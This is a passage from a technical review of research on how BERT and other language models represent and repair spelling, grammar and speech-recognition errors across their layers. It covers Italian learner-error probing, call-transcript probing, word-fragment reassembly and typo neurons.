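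The most detailed comparison, in Miaschi's doctoral thesis *Tracking Linguistic Abilities in Neural Language Models* (2022), uses real rather than synthetic errors. They come from essays by Italian pupils writing in their native language, which a schoolteacher had marked and corrected. Miaschi made a separate sentence pair for each error, so the two sentences in a pair always differed by one edit. He excluded omitted words and very rare types of error, which left 4,042 minimal pairs covering 18 types of error: ten grammatical, seven of spelling and one of vocabulary.

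He then trained a linear classifier to identify which sentence in a pair contained the error, using both sentences' [CLS] vectors from one layer at a time of a 12-layer Italian BERT. Accuracy was highest between layers 7 and 9 and fell towards the top layer, much as in English. Averaged over all layers, it was 87% for one common spelling mistake but barely above chance (50%) for several grammatical mistakes (see the table below).

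These scores depend heavily on the set-up, as the results for agreement errors show. In the English study, agreement errors were the easiest type to detect, at 95%, while in Italian the average over the layers was 54%. The English classifier could use every token and had 8,000 training sentences for this type. The Italian one used only [CLS], which may contain little about a single verb ending, and had 177 pairs for training and testing. The pupils' errors may also be harder to detect than simulated ones.

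When Miaschi gave the classifier single sentences instead of pairs, it did worse than a random baseline. He concludes that one cannot tell from BERT's vectors for a single sentence whether it contains a learner's error. This conclusion seems too strong, because his training sets were small, he used only [CLS], and classifiers in the English study and the 2026 study of decoders judged single sentences well.

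The layer profiles for individual error types are also noisy. Miaschi repeated the experiment with 64 pairs of each type, which makes the types comparable but gives each score a standard error of about six points. The peak at layers 7 to 9 is therefore more reliable for the whole collection than for any one type. One early peak looks real, though. Pupils often write "po" for "po'" ("a bit"), and the classifier detected this error best at layer 3 in both the full and the reduced data. The wrong word and its correction are the same in every pair, so the classifier can tell them apart without using grammar.

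### Distances between error and correction

Miaschi also compared the vectors without a classifier. At each layer, he computed the cosine distance (0 when two vectors point the same way) between the vectors of the wrong word and its correction, and between the [CLS] vectors of the erroneous and corrected sentences.

The two measures moved in opposite directions. The words' vectors were furthest apart in the early layers and converged towards the output, except for a second peak in distance at layer 7. The [CLS] vectors were almost identical at first and diverged from layer 7 on, though they stayed close. This is roughly what one would expect, because the sentences differ in only one word at layer 0 and that difference can reach [CLS] only through attention.

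The table's detection column gives the accuracy of Miaschi's classifier, averaged over the layers. The last column gives the slope of a line through the word distances from layer 1 to layer 12.

| Error | Example | Detection | Word distance, layer 12 | [CLS] distance, layer 12 | Change in word distance per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "po" for "po'" | "dopo un po" ("after a bit") | 87% | 0.30 | 0.13 | −0.001 |
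| Apostrophe | "d'avvero" for "davvero" ("really") | 70% | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.000 |
| Needless "h" | "ha" ("has") for "a" ("at") | 76% | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.028 |
| Other one-syllable words | "si" ("itself") for "sì" ("yes") | 73% | 0.18 | 0.03 | −0.027 |
| Vocabulary | "costante" ("constant") for "aderente" ("faithful") | 57% | 0.17 | 0.03 | −0.029 |
| Capital letter | "sara" for "Sara" | 63% | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.014 |
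| Preposition | "la parco" for "al parco" ("at the park") | 53% | 0.15 | 0.01 | −0.024 |
| Agreement with the subject | "there is many people" | 54% | 0.13 | 0.02 | −0.014 |

A needless "h" produces a real word, so the vectors for the correct and erroneous words start far apart, and a slope of −0.028 over eleven steps reduces the distance by about 0.3. Vocabulary errors behave the same way. In agreement errors, the verb and its wrong form start with more similar vectors, so they converge more slowly.

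Apostrophe errors and "po" are the exceptions. Their distances showed no overall trend, but grew from layer 7 to the output. One reason may be that BERT's tokenizer makes the apostrophe a separate token, so a missing or extra one changes the number of tokens. Another may be that the mistake can change the structure of the sentence. Some pupils write "perché c'è l'abbiamo" ("because there is we have it") for "perché ce l'abbiamo" ("because we have it"). The [CLS] vectors of these two sentences were 0.50 apart, compared with 0.08 when the only error was the missing apostrophe in "un ombra" ("a shadow"). Miaschi suspects that the model treated "è" ("is") as the main verb.

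From layer 7 on, the model also attended more to corrected words than to wrong ones, and spelling errors accounted for most of the difference. At the last layer, the attention that each head gave to a wrong word and to its correction correlated at 0.84 for noun gender errors but only at 0.34 for apostrophe errors.

The convergence of the words' vectors is the best evidence in the thesis that higher layers repair errors, but Miaschi gives no baseline for it. The vectors of unrelated words may also be closer together at some layers than at others, so the distance could shrink without any repair. Li, Liu and Gao found in 2023 that the English BERT's output vector for "the" had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to those of various adjectives, a distance of 0.31. If Italian BERT is at all similar, the distance of 0.30 for apostrophe errors is about the same as for an unrelated word, while the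 distance of 0.13 for agreement errors is clearly smaller. Measuring the distance between random words at every layer would show how much of the convergence is repair.

### A probe trained on correct sentences

To see whether errors disturb other information about a sentence, Miaschi used transferred probes, which are trained on correct text and tested on text with errors. Each probe is a linear regression that predicts one property of a sentence from its [CLS] vector at one layer. The 15 properties are sentence length, average word length, and the shares of 13 kinds of token, such as nouns, verbs and punctuation marks. The training data were 15,116 error-free sentences from the same essays.

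He then ran the probes on both sentences of each minimal pair. The target was always the property of the corrected sentence, and the score was the rank correlation (ρ) between predictions and targets. If an error left the vector unchanged, both sentences would get the same score. Miaschi and colleagues later found that sentence length can skew the results of probes of Italian BERT, but here the probes clearly beat a baseline that used only length, except when predicting length itself.

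Spelling and grammatical errors lowered the scores. Vocabulary errors hardly did, which makes sense because a pupil who writes "costante" for "aderente" has still written an adjective, so the share of adjectives stays the same. The gap between correct and erroneous sentences was much smaller in layers 10 to 12 than in the layers below. In "Carlo era bravo ha nascondersi" ("Carlo was good has hiding"), for example, the needless "h" turns a preposition into an auxiliary verb. The error's effect on the predicted share of auxiliaries was 0.063 at layer 1, 0.048 at layer 6 and 0.006 at layer 12.

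Several types of error did not follow this pattern. Wrong verbs caused about the same loss at every layer. Wrong pronouns did harm up to layer 9 and little after that, which led Miaschi to suggest that the model needs a deep analysis of the sentence to compensate for them. The effect of misspelled one-syllable words shrank through most of the layers and grew again at the last. One such error is writing "e" ("and") for "è" ("is"), which replaces a verb with a conjunction.

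### Repair or fading information

Miaschi concludes that BERT becomes progressively more robust to errors towards the output. At least part of the narrowing gap between scores on correct and erroneous sentences has a simpler explanation. The probes' scores on correct sentences also fall with depth, so the upper layers contain less information that the probes can recover and that an error could disrupt.

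Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe scores 0.80 on correct sentences and 0.70 on erroneous ones at layer 1, and 0.48 and 0.42 at layer 12. The gap narrows from 0.10 to 0.06, but errors lower the score by one-eighth at both layers, so layer 12 is no more robust than layer 1. Linear regression adds to the problem because, when a vector holds little useful information, it predicts something near the average for every sentence. Its predictions for the correct and the erroneous sentence then become similar even if nothing has repaired the error. The example with Carlo could be a case of this, and it is only one sentence, chosen as an illustration.

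The narrowing is also less general than the averages suggest. Miaschi had 165 combinations of a property and a class of errors, and the gap was smaller at the last layer than at the first in about 58% of them, or roughly 96. Chance alone would give about 82 or 83. The combinations also reuse the same sentences, so they are not independent, and the result is weak support for a general rule.

A drop in the score need not mean that the model lost information. At layer 1, the probe labels "ha" as an auxiliary verb, which it is. This counts as wrong only because the answer is scored against the sentence the pupil meant to write. A large gap in the lowest layers may therefore partly reflect correct labelling of what the pupil actually wrote. The shrinking gap could still be a sign of repair, with the model moving from what the pupil wrote to what the pupil meant, but this cannot be distinguished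 from fading information using the scores alone.

The distances between the [CLS] vectors add to the doubt, because they grow from layer 7 on while the probes' gap shrinks in layers 10 to 12. The two results are compatible, since vectors can differ in directions unrelated to any of the 15 properties. But "robust" then applies only to these properties, not to the vector as a whole.

### Transferred and retrained probes

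Part of any drop in probe performance on erroneous sentences may come from the probe. A probe trained on correct sentences learns how vectors encode a property in correct text. If an error shifts those vectors, they may still encode the property, but in a slightly different way that the probe can't detect. In that case, a probe retrained on text with errors can detect it.

Training on both kinds of text splits the drop into two parts. Write S(a, b) for the score of a probe trained on text a and tested on text b:

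S(correct, correct) − S(correct, errors) = [S(correct, correct) − S(errors, errors)] + [S(errors, errors) − S(correct, errors)]

The first bracket is the lost information, which even a probe retrained on sentences with errors cannot recover. The second is the mismatch between a probe trained on correct sentences and the erroneous sentences it is tested on. If the scores were 84 on correct text, 70 for the transferred probe and 80 for the retrained one, the total drop of 14 points would consist of 4 points of lost information and 10 points of mismatch.

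Someone who has trained a classifier on clean text and now has to run it on customers' emails needs the transferred score, because it reflects the drop in performance they will see. The retrained score is the one to use for finding out what BERT's layers contain, although a retrained probe may learn regularities of the errors, as the English classifiers seem to have done with rare words. Such regularities are easy to learn when the error generator uses only a few fixed substitutions.

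Miaschi used only transferred probes for his 15 properties. Some types of error had only 64 pairs, far too few to retrain the probes for each type. Yin and colleagues trained on text with errors, but to detect the errors, not to identify the tense or structure of the sentences containing them.

They did run one experiment in which the model itself learned from errors. The search procedure's errors had cut BERT's accuracy at recognising paraphrases to 46%. After fine-tuning on training data that included a small number of such errors, it scored 82% on the altered sentences, with almost no change on the original ones. Mismatch therefore seems to explain much of the original loss. However, the fine-tuning changed BERT as well as the classifier on top, so the result does not show that the original layers had kept the information. Kumar and colleagues had no such success with random typing errors,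 which recur far less often than grammatical errors drawn from short lists.

### Grammar, word classes and meaning

Miaschi did not test whether errors lower the scores for sentence structure and meaning or move their peaks. Sentence length and word length are surface properties, and the shares of nouns and verbs depend on word classes, not on how the words fit together. None of the 15 properties measures the depth of a parse tree, who did what to whom, or whether a sentence makes sense. The profiles therefore show only how pupils' mistakes affect the lower part of the ordering.

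The later journal article, *On Robustness and Sensitivity of a Neural Language Model* (Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues, 2022), partly fills this gap. Using the same kind of essays, the researchers measured what they call robustness, which is whether BERT's sentence vectors still capture how similar two sentences are in meaning when one contains an error. They also measured sensitivity, which is how far errors disturb surface properties and word classes. The type of error affected the two differently, and for both, the ranking of errors from most to least harmful changed from layer to layer.

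Which layers withstand errors depends on the type of error and on what the probe tests for, so any single statement about them is suspect. The similarity test measures whether the vectors of two sentences stay close, which they can do even when a probe for tense or for an odd word loses most of its accuracy. It therefore does not give a layer profile of semantic information in the 2019 sense.

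## Transcripts from speech recognition

Speech recognition software usually outputs real words even when it makes a mistake, whereas a typist who hits the wrong key usually produces a non-word such as "natuee", which BERT's tokenizer breaks into fragments. If a caller says "customer resolution is our primary motive" and the software writes "hour" for "our", BERT receives six ordinary words, and nothing at layer 0 marks any of them as wrong. The most similar typing errors are those that happen to make another word, such as "form" for "from".

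Even a transcript with no recognition errors can differ from the books and Wikipedia text BERT was trained on. Transcripts often lack punctuation and capital letters, and people speak less tidily than they write. A line such as "no so no i i don't can i have instead get a refund" may be an accurate record of what a caller said.

### Counting the errors

The usual measure is the word error rate. It compares the transcript with the words actually spoken and counts three kinds of error: a substitution (one word in place of another), a deletion (a missing word) and an insertion (an extra word). With N words spoken,

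word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / N

*Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (Shapira, Chazan and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of a recogniser that transcribes "The train from Boston is leaving on time" as "The train to Austin is leading again".

| Spoken | the | train | from | Boston | is | leaving | on | time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
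| Transcript | the | train | to | Austin | is | leading | again | (none) |
| Error | | | substitution | substitution | | substitution | substitution | deletion |

Four substitutions and one deletion in eight words give a word error rate of 5/8, or 62.5%. In the "hour" example, the rate is 1/6, or 16.7%. The word error rate can exceed 100% because insertions add to the errors but not to the number of words spoken.

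Feng, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *ASR-GLUE*, had six people read test sentences aloud and classified the speech recogniser's mistakes. Most often, it confused words that sound alike, as when "couldn't lift his son" became "couldn't lived his son". It also ran words together, so that "stand for" became "Stanford", which counts as a substitution and a deletion. It dropped short words too, and occasionally added some ("this after afternoon"). Even without added noise, its word error rate on the same film-review sentences was 11.5% for one speaker and 38.4% for another.

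### Probing BERT on call transcripts

Kumar, Sundararaman and Vepa (2021), in *What BERT Based Language Models Learn in Spoken Transcripts*, probed BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on real call-centre conversations, where the recogniser's average word error rate was 18.4%. They also made two adapted versions of RoBERTa by continuing its fill-in-the-blank training, one on typed dialogues and the other, ASRoBERTa, on transcripts of 1,000 hours of calls and 960 hours of audiobooks.

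Linear probes tested for information about the conversation itself, the "channel" (who is speaking and whose turn it is) and the recognition errors. Most tasks used the vector of the special first token as input. To classify a single word as right or wrong, the probe used that word's vector. The labels for this task came from aligning the transcript with one typed by people. Each task had 10,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples, with classes of equal size.

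The table shows F1 scores, except in the last row. The baseline model uses only sequences of up to four words. The last column is for a model fine-tuned on the task.

| Group | Task | Baseline | BERT-base | ASRoBERTa | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Is the speech disfluent? | 66.6 | 64.2 | 73.1 | 74.2 |
| Conversation | Is there a pause of over 5 seconds? | 70.1 | 73.7 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
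| Conversation | Are two people talking at once? | 60.9 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 95.5 |
| Conversation | What kind of question is it? | 69.5 | 69.4 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Channel | Is the speaker the agent or the customer? | 79.8 | 79.2 | 84.0 | 85.9 |
| Channel | Will the reply be long or short? | 65.3 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 70.6 |
| Channel | Has the speaker finished? | 58.3 | 65.3 | 67.5 | 70.4 |
| Recognition | Is this word right or wrong? | 54.3 | 67.1 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
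| Recognition | Wrong word: insertion | 50.3 | 55.7 | 60.9 | 61.7 |
| Recognition | Wrong word: deletion just before it | 49.3 | 60.5 | 64.3 | 66.2 |
| Recognition | Wrong word: substitution | 41.3 | 48.8 | 55.7 | 54.3 |
| Recognition | Average miss when estimating the word error rate, in points (lower is better) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 7.4 | 6.3 |

BERT-base does no better than the baseline on several tasks, including disfluency, speaker and word error rate. A high score on one of these tasks, such as 79.2 for telling agents from customers, is therefore weak evidence that BERT's vectors hold anything beyond typical phrases. BERT clearly beats the baseline on overlapping speech and wrong words, which both depend on how a word fits with the others.

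ASRoBERTa's vectors separate wrong words from right ones with an F1 of 73%, but they do poorly at identifying the type of error. Fine-tuning raises the F1 for detecting errors only to 75.6%. One explanation is that the recogniser replaces misheard words with plausible ones, so the errors often can't be detected from the text alone.

Kumar and colleagues probed layer by layer but published only one score per task, so their probing results can't be compared across layers. They reported figures by layer only for attention. When they gave ASRoBERTa two consecutive turns of a call, little attention passed between the turns after the first two layers. If an agent asks for a date of birth and the customer replies "ninth march ninety four", the model needs to connect the two turns, but attention linked such answers to the right question in only 10% of cases. After additional training to judge whether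 one turn follows another, as in BERT's second training exercise, the figure rose to 43%, and attention between the turns increased most in the final layers. The training exercise therefore partly determines which layers connect two sentences, at least as measured by attention.

### What training on transcripts costs

ASRoBERTa beat the version trained on typed dialogues on every probe, by 0.9 to 4.9 points. To see whether it had lost anything, Kumar's team used newspaper sentences with known dependency trees and measured how often each model's attention connected a word to the word that grammatically governs it.

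| Link | Trained on typed dialogues | Trained on transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| All links | 34.9 | 31.4 |
| Subject and verb | 56.4 | 54.1 |
| Direct object and verb | 78.9 | 75.2 |
| Preposition and its object | 71.7 | 60.9 |
| Possessive and noun | 83.9 | 68.4 |
| Clause as the object of a verb | 54.2 | 35.0 |
| Number and noun | 78.6 | 54.2 |

The transcript model did worse on 82% of the types of dependency link. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it lost much of its understanding of these relations, and suggest that unpunctuated, error-filled text taught it to ignore them. The losses are large for some links but small for subjects and objects. The drop for numbers may occur because the call transcripts spell numbers out, while newspapers often use digits. The test measures attention on written English, so it can't show whether the hidden vectors lost the same information or whether the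 model handles the grammar of speech badly.

*GSLM2* (November 2026), a later paper on speech generation, reports that training a text model on transcripts left its score on a test of grammatical sentences about the same. Its models and data are very different from Kumar's, so the loss of grammar is a risk to check for when adapting a model rather than a certain result.

The two models showed the same pattern on outside data, a set of telephone conversations with mostly grammatical, punctuated sentences. The model trained on typed dialogues was better at identifying what a speaker was doing, such as asking or agreeing (68.7% against 67.0%), while the transcript model was better at finding disfluencies (72.0% against 68.4%). Adapting a model to noisy text helps most when the text it will be used on has the same kind of noise. If it will be used on both clean and noisy text, its training data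 should still include clean text.

### The cost on tasks

In a study that predates BERT, *Spoken SQuAD*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) converted Wikipedia passages to synthetic speech and back to text, with a word error rate of 22.7%. The average F1 score of five question-answering systems fell from 74.5 to 55.4. The full effect of the errors was larger, because the researchers had removed questions whose answers no longer appeared in the transcripts.

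In one transcript, the recogniser turned "San Bernardino area" into "San Bernardino harry". Asked who considers Los Angeles County a separate area, one system answered "riverside san bernardino harry", apparently because "who" called for a person's name. When the system also received the sounds of each word, it correctly answered "the United States Census Bureau". Training on transcripts helped more generally, raising the F1 scores of two systems by almost 7 points with about half as much training data.

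In *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT to extract what a user wants from requests such as booking a train. Its F1 score fell from 93.4 on typed requests to 82.4 when the same requests were converted to synthetic speech and transcribed by a recogniser. Recognition changed 14.5% of the words but 40.8% of the details the model had to extract, such as names and times. For example, "Leicester" became "lester".

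Fine-tuning on a mixture of clean text and four kinds of altered text raised the score on transcripts to 89.9 and left the score on clean text at 93.3. When Liu and colleagues removed recognition errors from the mixture but kept changed words, paraphrases and disfluencies, BERT scored only 83.5 on transcripts. Robustness to the other kinds of noise barely transferred to transcripts, which suggests that training on typing errors would help little with them.

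The researchers also tested BERT on 240 requests people spoke aloud, where it scored 65.2, or 69.1 after training on the mixture. Synthetic speech therefore understates the difficulty. Recognition errors are only part of the reason, since unusual phrasing contributed to 44% of the mistakes the researchers examined. In a separate test, removing self-corrections such as "Liverpool, sorry I mean Cambridge" recovered about 5 points, while repeated words did no harm.

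Shapira and colleagues tested four large language models, including GPT-4o-mini, on transcripts of long conversations. Summaries did not become significantly worse until the word error rate reached about 20%, though this threshold ranged from 7% to 30% depending on the model. The word error rate counts errors in all words equally, but the kind of word also mattered. Correcting only names was among the most efficient repairs for summaries and question answering, while correcting only verbs helped little.

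Transcription errors also lower the scores of stronger models. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) gave four large language models a correct passage and a transcribed question. When the recogniser got 7% of the characters wrong, the models kept about 96% of their F1 score. When it got half of them wrong, they kept between 63% and 71%, and the F1 score of the model that did best on clean text fell from 0.87 to 0.59.

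A single wrong character could turn a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into one about the calendar of the "first dynasty". Telling the models that the question might contain recognition errors did not help, probably because the transcript no longer contained the information they needed. Errors can also improve answers by accident. In *VākQA*, a 2026 benchmark of spoken questions in Telugu, transcripts made 11.9% of answers worse and 4.8% better.

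### Which layer results carry over from typing errors

Results on typing errors that depend on word fragments should not apply to transcripts. Many typing errors do severe damage in BERT's lowest layers because the input no longer contains any of the correct word's tokens, whereas a recognition error such as "hour" gives layer 1 an intact vector for a different word. A classifier at layer 0 should also find few recognition errors, since the one Yin and colleagues trained on grammatical errors probably relied on rare words.

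The peak at layers 7 to 9 is more likely to carry over. Spotting "hour" requires comparing it with its neighbours, and classifiers did this best in those layers for both English and Italian learners' errors. But a layer can only detect an error that clashes with its context, and "the calendar of the first dynasty" reads normally. Even where the meaning is odd, as with the plane that "laughed on the runway", BERT's vectors may not stand out.

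It is less clear whether higher layers repair the damage. In the Italian learner study, the closest case to a transcription error is "ha" for "a", which sound the same. The vectors for the two words became more similar in layers nearer the output. *Encoder-Decoder Models Can Benefit from Pre-trained Masked Language Models* (2020) plotted BERT's last-layer vectors for eight words that learners often misuse. The vectors clustered by word, whether or not the word was right in its sentence, and separated into correct and incorrect uses only after fine-tuning on error detection. Both results can be true because a vector may move some way towards the intended word and still be most similar to the written one. Without fine-tuning, the layer-12 vector for a mistaken "hour" is probably still similar to the vector for a correct "hour".

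Transcripts also have more errors per sentence than the minimal pairs in those studies. At a word error rate of 18%, if errors fell independently and were all substitutions, both neighbours of a word would be correct only 67% of the time (0.82 × 0.82). The context needed to detect or correct one error therefore often contains another. Missing punctuation could change the layer profile for sentence length even in a transcript with no wrong words, because the full stop is one of the tokens that carry information about length in BERT's higher layers.

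### Models that take audio directly

Some models process speech directly, without a transcript. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, probed 16 audio models on 71 tasks, using 116,300 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences in synthetic speech. Syntax became readable in the lower-middle layers, and word forms such as verb agreement only near the top. In BERT, a word's inflection is readable from layer 0, whereas an audio model must first identify the word. Accuracy on contrasts of meaning, such as whether a kettle or a hammer is used for boiling, peaked at about 65%. Scores dropped sharply in the last layers of models trained on audio alone, but held steady or improved in models trained to transcribe speech. The study used one clear English voice, so it doesn't show how noise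 or misheard words affect these layers.

Models that take audio directly can still make transcription errors, because some seem to transcribe internally. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared the audio model Ultravox with a speech recogniser feeding the same language model. Both misrecognised "mountie" as "Amante" and then gave the same wrong answer. In Ultravox, words from the spoken sentence could be decoded mainly at layer 20 of 32 and above. Erasing the directions in the vectors that encoded text cut accuracy to almost zero, while erasing the same number of random directions reduced it much less. In noise, the system with the separate recogniser lost less accuracy than the audio models Billa tested, but Jung and Choi found the reverse with a different audio model in Korean.

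## How models repair misspelled words inside the network

In Italian BERT, the vectors of a wrong word and its correction grow more similar towards the output, which could be repair or just a side effect of depth. Researchers test for repair more directly by switching off parts of a model, copying vectors from one run into another, or adding new layers, and then measuring the effect. Most of this work is on decoders, so only some of it applies to BERT.

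### Putting split words back together

A typing error usually causes the tokenizer to split a word into fragments, as when "natuee" becomes "nat", "ue" and "e". Language models routinely combine fragments, because tokenizers also split many correctly spelled words.

To see where this happens, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". They ran the pieces through four decoders, preceded by the 100 tokens that came before the word in the original text. At each layer they checked whether the last piece's vector was closer to the input vector of "cats" than to the input vector of any other token. In Llama 2 7B, this was true for more than 80% of words at about layer 15, the best layer. When they swapped, deleted or inserted a letter instead, the figure was about 40%. The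 model often recovers a misspelled word, but much less reliably than a correctly spelled word that has been split in an unusual way.

The repair seems to happen in two steps. In the first two or three layers, the word's last piece attends strongly to the earlier ones. Feed-forward networks then add a vector that resembles the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues deleted the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in only about 5% of layers, the share of recovered words fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random outputs had little effect.

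*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) separates the two steps by copying activity between runs. Llama 2 7B joins "po" and "or" into "poor" but does badly with "err" and "or" for "error". Both words end in the same piece, so the difference must come from the piece before it. The researchers copied the second layer's attention output from the run on "poor" into the same place in the run on "error". Over 6,409 such pairs, this moved the final vector 53% of the way towards that of the word the output was copied from. In pairs that shared their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output did almost nothing (1%), while copying the feed-forward output closed 53% of the gap. Attention therefore carries information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one.

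A failed join can make the model misidentify where a word ends. Splitting "advanced" into "advance" and "d" led the model to predict continuations such as "raft", apparently because it treated "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft".

The two steps appeared in all twelve decoders the researchers tested, but their depth varied. Models that encode the relative positions of tokens needed 1 to 5 layers, while models with a learned vector for each absolute position needed 5 to 10. BERT also uses learned absolute positions, so if it behaves like those decoders, joining fragments could take up half or more of BERT-base's 12 layers. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that models with learned absolute positions need more layers because they must first determine which token comes directly before another.

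Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, compared the similarity of BERT's word vectors with a similarity score from WordNet, a dictionary database. For verbs and for nouns with a single meaning, the early layers did worse on pairs that included a word BERT had split into pieces. The gap narrowed in later layers because the split words improved faster, but it did not close completely. At the best layer for each kind of pair, the correlation with the WordNet score for single-meaning nouns was 0.49 when BERT had split neither word, 0.41 when it had split one and 0.43 when it had split both. Rare words are more likely to be split, but a similar gap remained in a subset balanced for frequency. Nouns with several meanings showed no such gap. All the words were spelled correctly, so the study shows that BERT reassembles words gradually, but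 not how well it handles misspellings.

The most extreme test splits every word into single characters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that this lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by only 3.5 to 7.8 points on four question-answering tests, and that about 96% of the original tokens could be read from its hidden vectors. Llama 3.2 3B lost 31 to 36 points. Removing the directions of the recovered words from the early layers onward sharply reduced accuracy, while removing them only from later layers did little harm. Stopping the characters of a word from attending to one another in the first five layers reduced recovery. However, Qwen2.5 7B lost only 2 to 9 points although barely half of its words were recoverable, so recovery does not fully explain robustness.

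### Typo neurons and typo heads

A model reading a typo has to deal with wrong letters as well as join fragments. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the parts of a network that respond to wrong letters. They asked ten decoders from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", and kept only the definitions that each model answered correctly.

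They then inserted a random letter or digit into an important word, which might turn "young" into "youneg". Since this also changes the number of tokens, they made a control version with the correct spelling but the same number of pieces, "y" and "oung". A neuron, in this study, is one number in the expanded vector inside a feed-forward network. The score of neuron n is

Δ_n = s_n(typo) − max(s_n(clean), s_n(split))

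where s_n is its average activation at the altered words and just before the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is 0.9 on typos, 0.2 on clean text and 0.5 on split words. Its score is 0.4, since 0.5 of its activation is a response to splitting alone. Tsuji's team called the top 0.5% of neurons typo neurons.

In Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, many of these neurons were in the last fifth of the layers. In Gemma 2, they were common in the first fifth and rare in the last. All three families had many in the middle layers. With 16 typos per definition, the number in Gemma 2's late layers also rose, so these positions are not fixed.

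The researchers then set the output of the typo neurons to zero, and did the same with an equal number of random neurons. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. Accuracy on clean text was 100% before any change because of how the researchers chose the definitions.

| Model | Typos, intact model | Typos, random neurons off | Typos, typo neurons off | Clean, random neurons off | Clean, typo neurons off |
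|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86 | 87 | 73 | 98 | 84 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95 | 94 | 91 | 98 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 | 93 | 80 | 99 | 83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92 | 92 | 80 | 98 | 86 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96 | 96 | 85 | 99 | 93 |

The typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but they seem to do more than handle typos. In six of the ten models, switching them off lowered the score by more points on clean text than on text with typos. The test design explains part of this difference, because the clean set contains only questions that the model had answered correctly, so the score on that set could only fall. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons also help with general grammar or word structure.

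The evidence for specialised attention heads, the parallel attention calculations within each layer, is weaker. The heads that reacted most to typos spread their attention more evenly over the text rather than focusing on a few tokens. Switching off the top 1.5% of them in Gemma 2 27B lowered accuracy on typos from 95% to 67%, but switching off random heads lowered it further, to 33%. These heads mattered more than random ones only in the smaller Gemma and Qwen models.

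### Neighbouring tokens and wider context

Tsuji and colleagues propose that neurons in the early and late layers repair a typo from nearby tokens, while neurons in the middle layers repair it from the wider context. They also propose that either the early or the late group can make its repair without the other. For "a youneg swan", the nearby tokens would be the fragments "you" and "neg", and the wider context would be that the phrase is a definition and mentions a bird.

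The researchers inferred this from where the neurons were and from earlier research on what early, middle and late layers of decoders do. They did not test it by changing the context. Their best supporting result compares 100 definitions that a Gemma 2 model answered correctly despite a typo with 100 that it got wrong. More typo neurons were active between 20% and 40% of the way up the network when the model succeeded. In the two larger models, more were active in the earliest layers when the model failed. The researchers concede that they cannot distinguish neurons that fix a typo from neurons that the typo disturbs with their method.

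Other work suggests that a word's own letters matter at more than one depth. *Word Form Matters* (2025) measured attention in three decoders on words with scrambled letters. The last fragment of a word attended more to that word's fragments when the scrambling was worse. This was true from the first layer, and the attention rose again in the higher layers. Kaplan and colleagues also found that removing the preceding text reduced word recovery only slightly.

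Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, traced the effects of damage through five decoders with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave a model a damaged text, for example one with shuffled letters inside words, and replaced some of its hidden vectors with those from the undamaged text. In early layers, the replacement changed the answer most at the damaged words. In later layers it had more effect at the intact words, and eventually at the final token. This is consistent with early layers processing words and later layers processing the sentence. But a decoder makes its prediction from the final token, so information has to reach that token even when nothing needs repair. The shift therefore shows where information goes, but is weaker evidence of where the model repairs the damage.

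### What carries over to BERT

BERT also has attention and feed-forward networks, so it can probably join word fragments in the same two steps, but it is unlikely to do so in the same layers. The layers differ even between two decoders, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, and Tsuji and colleagues did not test any encoders such as BERT.

BERT differs from decoder models in two ways that matter for typos. It can use the words after a typo as well as those before it, so it has more evidence for repairing a word in place. Its top layers are also trained to predict the token that belongs at the current position, sometimes after a random token has replaced it. A decoder's top layers are trained to predict the next token, which Kaplan and colleagues think may be why the original word becomes harder to recover after layer 15. So a late typo neuron in Llama 3 might have no counterpart in BERT, and BERT might go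 on repairing a word up to its last layer.

### Extra layers below and above BERT

The most direct intervention on BERT itself is *BERTwich* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2023), which argues that fine-tuning adapts a model to a task without changing it deeply enough to handle unusual spelling. Srivastava and Chiang therefore added untrained layers to BERT-base, placing one below layer 1, one above layer 12, one in each position, or two above layer 12. They then continued BERT's fill-in-the-blank training, updating all the layers, on about a tenth of Wikipedia with errors in 5% of the letters.

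They replaced one letter in every word of a set of film reviews with the letter on a neighbouring key, then measured the cosine similarity between each word's vector and that of its correct spelling. The last two columns show the percentage of these misspelled reviews that the model correctly classified as positive or negative. The final column gives the best result from fine-tuning on a mixture of clean text and text with errors.

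| Model | Similarity, layer 1 | Similarity, layer 12 | Similarity, top added layer | Fine-tuned on clean text | Fine-tuned with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 0.13 | 0.24 | none | 51.5 | 66.1 |
| Retrained, no new layers | 0.27 | 0.54 | none | 56.4 | 73.8 |
| Retrained, new bottom layer | 0.44 | 0.57 | none | 57.1 | 74.7 |
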